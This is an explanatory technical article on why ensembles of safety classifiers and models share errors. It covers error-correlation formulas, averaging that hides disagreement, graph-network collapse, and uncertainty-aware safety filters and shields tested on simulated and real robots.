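### Where shared errors come from

Wrong labels are the most direct cause. Suppose the people who labelled a delivery robot's recordings marked driving towards glass doors as safe. Every member learns to classify it as safe, even if each trains on its own random sample of the recordings.

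Language models, which learn from much the same text, often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

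If a pretrained encoder misses a feature, all the members that start from it miss that feature too. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that similar models may make similar errors on the same input, and defines a separate measure for models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. But a common origin isn't always visible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing members with more accurate ones can make their agreement less informative.

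Networks with the same architecture and training method tend to extrapolate alike far from the training data. If clear floor was safe in every recording, all members may rate a clear but wet floor as safe. Other hazards never appear in the recordings, so the members are not trained to avoid them. For example, a robot that has only worked on one level has never seen a staircase from above. An attacker can also search for an input that misleads all members at once, which is probably easier the more alike they are.

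### Why more members stop helping

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two language models that judge the same claims. It applies equally to two safety classifiers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of unsafe states that the two members wrongly call safe, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

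Suppose an ensemble's two members miss 10% and 5% of unsafe states. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of unsafe states are missed by both. At a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 2.5%, so disagreement reveals only half of the better member's errors. If the weaker member makes all of the better one's errors, both miss the same 5% and disagreement reveals none of the better member's errors.

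For a larger ensemble, suppose the errors of all M members have the same variance v, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has the variance

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first. The expected variance among the members' scores, with the usual correction for small samples, is v(1 − ρ). In the table, v is 1.

| Correlation ρ | Variance among the members | Error variance of the average, 5 members | Error variance of the average, 50 members | Independent members that 50 are worth |
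|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

As the members' errors become more correlated, the members disagree less but the error of their average grows, so a small spread in their predictions doesn't prove that they are accurate.

Measured correlations can be high. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading language models that was worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 in this formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 models on rough numerical estimates. In three of four comparisons, averaging the models' estimates left their systematic errors practically unchanged, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold. Wrong reference answers weren't the main cause. An audit found possible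 mistakes in 5.5% of them, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

Choosing more varied members helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's verdicts with a simple classifier on its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. However, a mix of encoders and training methods seemed to help the ensemble of thirty driving classifiers considerably.

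### Averaging can hide disagreement

Averaging several networks within each member can also hide disagreement. Suppose a single network returns either 0.05 or 0.95 for an unfamiliar state, with equal probability, depending on its starting values. The standard deviation between single networks is then 0.45. It falls to 0.11 between members that each average 16 such networks, and to 0.06 if they each average 64. All members then return about 0.5, as they would for a state that ends badly half the time by chance.

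When networks are averaged in groups, the disagreement among all of them, measured as mutual information, is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. As the groups grow, nearly all of it shifts to within the groups. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this shift the collapse of epistemic uncertainty. An engineer who compares only the groups' averages doesn't measure the disagreement within them.

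Kirsch first fitted small networks to four noisy points on a sine curve and formed ten groups of these networks. As he increased the number of networks in each group from 1 to 64, disagreement between the groups shrank towards zero, even far from the four points.

He then trained 24 image classifiers on small photographs of animals and vehicles and showed them photographs of house numbers. He divided the 24 into ever larger groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about the house numbers, and their disagreement became somewhat worse at distinguishing house numbers from familiar photographs. Part of this decline may be because two groups give a poorer estimate of the spread than 24 do. The sine-curve test avoided this problem because it always used ten groups.

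Engineers rarely build ensembles of ensembles, but Kirsch suspects that a single wide network already behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. He trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits. As he widened the networks, they disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten differing sub-networks from one wide network, and these disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits his hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

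He also points to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function, though he calls the link speculative. But in Ghasemipour and colleagues' analysis of pessimistic targets, infinitely wide networks keep deviations that depend on their starting values.

The wider digit networks had a slightly higher AUROC for separating unfamiliar pictures of clothing from digits. Their disagreement was smaller everywhere but still ranked the pictures about as well. An engineer may therefore lose little by resetting the threshold for each new ensemble, but will miss unfamiliar states if the old threshold stays in place. Kirsch cites other work in which the ranking did get worse, with similar networks trained on photographs.

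### Graph networks that learn the same function

A graph neural network makes predictions for connected items, such as stretches of road, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring items. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five such networks from different starting values on eight datasets. In earlier work on images, an ensemble gave the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for numerical predictions. Most of this gain came from slightly better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

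The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. On a benchmark of traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere. On a measure of uncertainty where lower is better, the ensemble scored 2.39 and a single network scored 2.51. A baseline that gave every road the same estimate and error range did better than both, scoring 1.37.

Vieira and colleagues also trained ensembles on items in a graph whose neighbours had few links to one another, then tested them on items whose neighbours had many. On one dataset, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet its advantage over a single network stayed below 3%. This suggests the members kept agreeing while their errors grew.

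Their explanation is that these networks favour predictions that change little between neighbours. Suppose three stretches of road lie in a row. Sensors measure speeds of 80 and 90 km/h on the outer two, and each member estimates the speed m on the middle one. The roughness of an estimate is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours:

(m − 80)² + (90 − m)² = 50 + 2(m − 85)²

If the members' average roughness is at most 60, the average of (m − 85)² is at most 5, so their estimates have a standard deviation of at most 2.2 km/h. The members still agree on roughly 85 km/h even if a crash has stopped the traffic on the middle stretch. Vieira and colleagues prove a general version of this limit, which allows more disagreement for items poorly connected to labelled ones. The proof assumes that the predictions are smooth, which the design of these networks encourages but doesn't guarantee.

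The collapse can be avoided, even on graphs. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network, which learns a distribution over its weights, scored 1.32 on the traffic data, slightly better than the constant estimate. In other settings, disagreement helped predict falls into lava in CoinRun and ranked predictions by reliability on the USB task. The ensembles of accident classifiers also kept most of their advantage over the average member in unseen towns.

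### Counting the unfamiliar as a hazard

Agreement doesn't prove that a state is safe, so engineers can separately measure how familiar the state is and treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) took an early step in this direction in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. They trained an ensemble to predict the next state and whether it is catastrophic, using simulations that varied conditions such as the width of a car. In a new environment, the planner calculates the share of members that predict a likely catastrophe at each predicted state, adds up these shares, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the expected reward.

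The cars in training were at most 0.1 units wide. With a car twice that width, the ensemble method was the only one tested that completed a tight right turn. But in the pole-balancing task, where the agent had learned to balance poles up to 0.8 units long, it failed in nearly every episode with poles of 1.5 units or more, though later than agents using the other methods. The agent also receives no penalty for a danger that no ensemble member predicts.

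Seo and colleagues remove this dependence by counting unfamiliarity itself as a failure. Their filter works with the latent states of a world model, and they build it as follows:

1. Train the world model and a failure classifier on recordings.
2. Train an ensemble of five or ten further networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network returns a mean and a variance.
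3. Measure how much the predicted distributions diverge.
4. Set a threshold for this divergence using held-out recordings.
5. Learn the safety value function and fallback policy, with every transition above the threshold counting as a failure.

The divergence u is the entropy of the members' average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions:

u = H((1/K) Σ fₖ) − (1/K) Σ H(fₖ), with H(f) = −ln ∫ f²

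where fₖ is the distribution that member k predicts and K is the number of members. It has the same structure as the mutual information between safety classifiers, with a different entropy that is easier to compute for bell curves. For two members that predict a position with the same standard deviation σ but with means a distance d apart, it becomes

u = ln(2 / (1 + e^(−d²/(4σ²))))

Suppose the means are 1 cm apart. If both members predict random variation of 1 cm, u is 0.12. If both predict only 0.25 cm, u is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. The variance of the means is the same in both cases, but the predictions contradict each other only in the second.

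For each held-out recording, Seo and colleagues find a level that u exceeds in only a small, chosen share of the steps. They then set the threshold ε by applying conformal prediction to these levels. The resulting guarantee covers only new recordings of the same kind as the training data. It limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions by mistake, but not how often it overlooks unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none.

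The new margin function is

min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}

where l(z) is the failure classifier's margin for the latent state z and κ is a positive constant. With a κ of 1, an ε of 0.4 and a u of 0.6, the second term is −0.2. The transition counts as a failure even if the classifier returns a margin of 3. The recursion for the safety value function then passes this warning back to earlier states, so the filter can turn away before the system has no choice but to enter unfamiliar territory.

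The measure has to include the action, because a world model can predict a familiar-looking state after an unfamiliar action. This happened when the imagined car jumped out of the hazard to a safe spot.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

In one test, a simulated car had to stay within 0.6 metres of the centre line. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The table shows how well value functions based on different measures of unfamiliarity classified the car's states.

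| Measure | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, calibrated threshold | 93% | 95% |
| Divergence, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Divergence, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Variance of the members' means | 88% | 97% |
| Rarity of the latent state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Rarity of the latent state alone | 99% | 56% |

The ensemble's disagreement identified a hazard that appeared in no recording, which is strong evidence that members do not always extrapolate alike. The threshold mattered more than the choice between divergence and variance. The test was also favourable to the approach, because the area missing from the recordings was the dangerous one. The filter would have blocked that area even if it had been harmless.

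On the block-pulling task, each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions. A latent safety filter with no measure of unfamiliarity failed in 30% of runs. Adding the divergence cut this to 20% and raised the success rate from 68% to 72%, but the filter intervened 38% of the time instead of 7%. Another version, which learned only from successful runs and had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28% of runs, so examples of known failures remain valuable.

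Seo and colleagues also had a real robot arm pull blocks from a Jenga tower. Their data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 that toppled the tower and 150 random movements without contact. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, with a filter checking each action. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the one that ignored uncertainty. When a person controlled the arm, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but corrected erratic movements.

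### Letting the familiar region grow

The recordings in these experiments never change, so whatever is unfamiliar at the start stays forbidden. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents a method, Dyna-SAuR, that extends the familiar region while the agent learns. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the data collected so far, then trains a filter entirely on the models' predictions. A predicted run ends in failure if harm occurs or if the epistemic uncertainty exceeds a limit. The agent collects new data under this filter, and the method retrains the models on the larger dataset so that the next filter can permit more.

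The two simulated tasks were moving a cart to a goal while balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods. On the cart, it failed at most once per run. It earned at least as much reward as the two other methods designed for safety, but less than a method with no safety mechanism.

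Safety in the predicted runs carries over to the real system only if the models are accurate wherever their uncertainty is low. This condition fails if the models confidently share an error. The method also needs some initial data and scales less well to complex robots. The walker has 17 state variables, compared with four for the cart. Its reward stopped improving, probably because the familiar region grew too slowly.

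*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the ensemble with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose predicted variance grows with distance from the data. For each proposed action, the shield predicts the states that would follow if the agent took it and a backup controller then steered for N steps. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows the action only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in a smaller region that the backup controller never leaves.

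If each step adds a risk of at most one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. The proof has several conditions:

- Engineers already have the backup controller and the region it never leaves.
- The system's motion changes gradually with the state and action.
- The Gaussian processes' error estimates are reliable.
- The predicted states follow approximately a bell curve.

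The first condition is hard to meet, because proving that a controller never leaves a region usually requires knowing the dynamics the method is supposed to learn. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller for a one-legged hopping robot from the simulator's dynamics.

The shielded agent had some violations early in training, before the models' error estimates had become reliable, so the guarantee did not hold during that period. By the end of training, it had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks.

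Computing time is another limit. For an exact Gaussian process, it grows with the cube of the amount of data, so the researchers used approximations. On the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, even though the robot collected the full reward for staying upright.

### Errors that familiarity cannot reveal

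The unfamiliarity check can have the same blind spots as the classifiers. In Seo and colleagues' filter, all ensemble members predict the latent states of a single world model. If its encoder discards an obstacle, as in Mootz and colleagues' ball maze, the next latent state can still be easy to predict. The members then agree, so the filter treats the transition as familiar. World models with separate encoders would share fewer such errors, but they would still learn from the same recordings.

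A Gaussian process has a similar weakness. The common type that Goodall and Belardinelli use assumes that similar states behave alike, so it can return a low variance for a narrow patch of ice between two well-tested stretches of road.

A familiar state can also carry a wrong label. If the delivery robot's recordings contain hundreds of drives towards glass doors, all wrongly labelled safe, the world model predicts these scenes well and the classifiers agree that they are safe. More recordings with the same wrong label would only strengthen the agreement. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions for familiar transitions can be imprecise or biased, which makes the filter imprecise.

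Contradictions can expose some errors on familiar inputs. Gorbett and colleagues asked language models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, both are wrong about the same one, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. Engineers could test safety classifiers in a similar way. At the same speed, a car can't become safer by starting closer to a wall. If every member rates the nearer position as safe and the farther one as unsafe, they all share at least one error.

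This check misses consistent errors, in which both models reject the true claim and accept the false one. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed 5% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the method and dataset. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to find false claims among those that both models accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

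To measure how often agreement is wrong in a particular system, engineers can randomly sample states that all members classify as safe and check whether each one is, for instance in a simulator or on a test track. If none of 300 sampled states is unsafe, the error rate across all states that the members unanimously classify as safe is below 1% with 95% confidence. The result applies only to the conditions from which the sample came.
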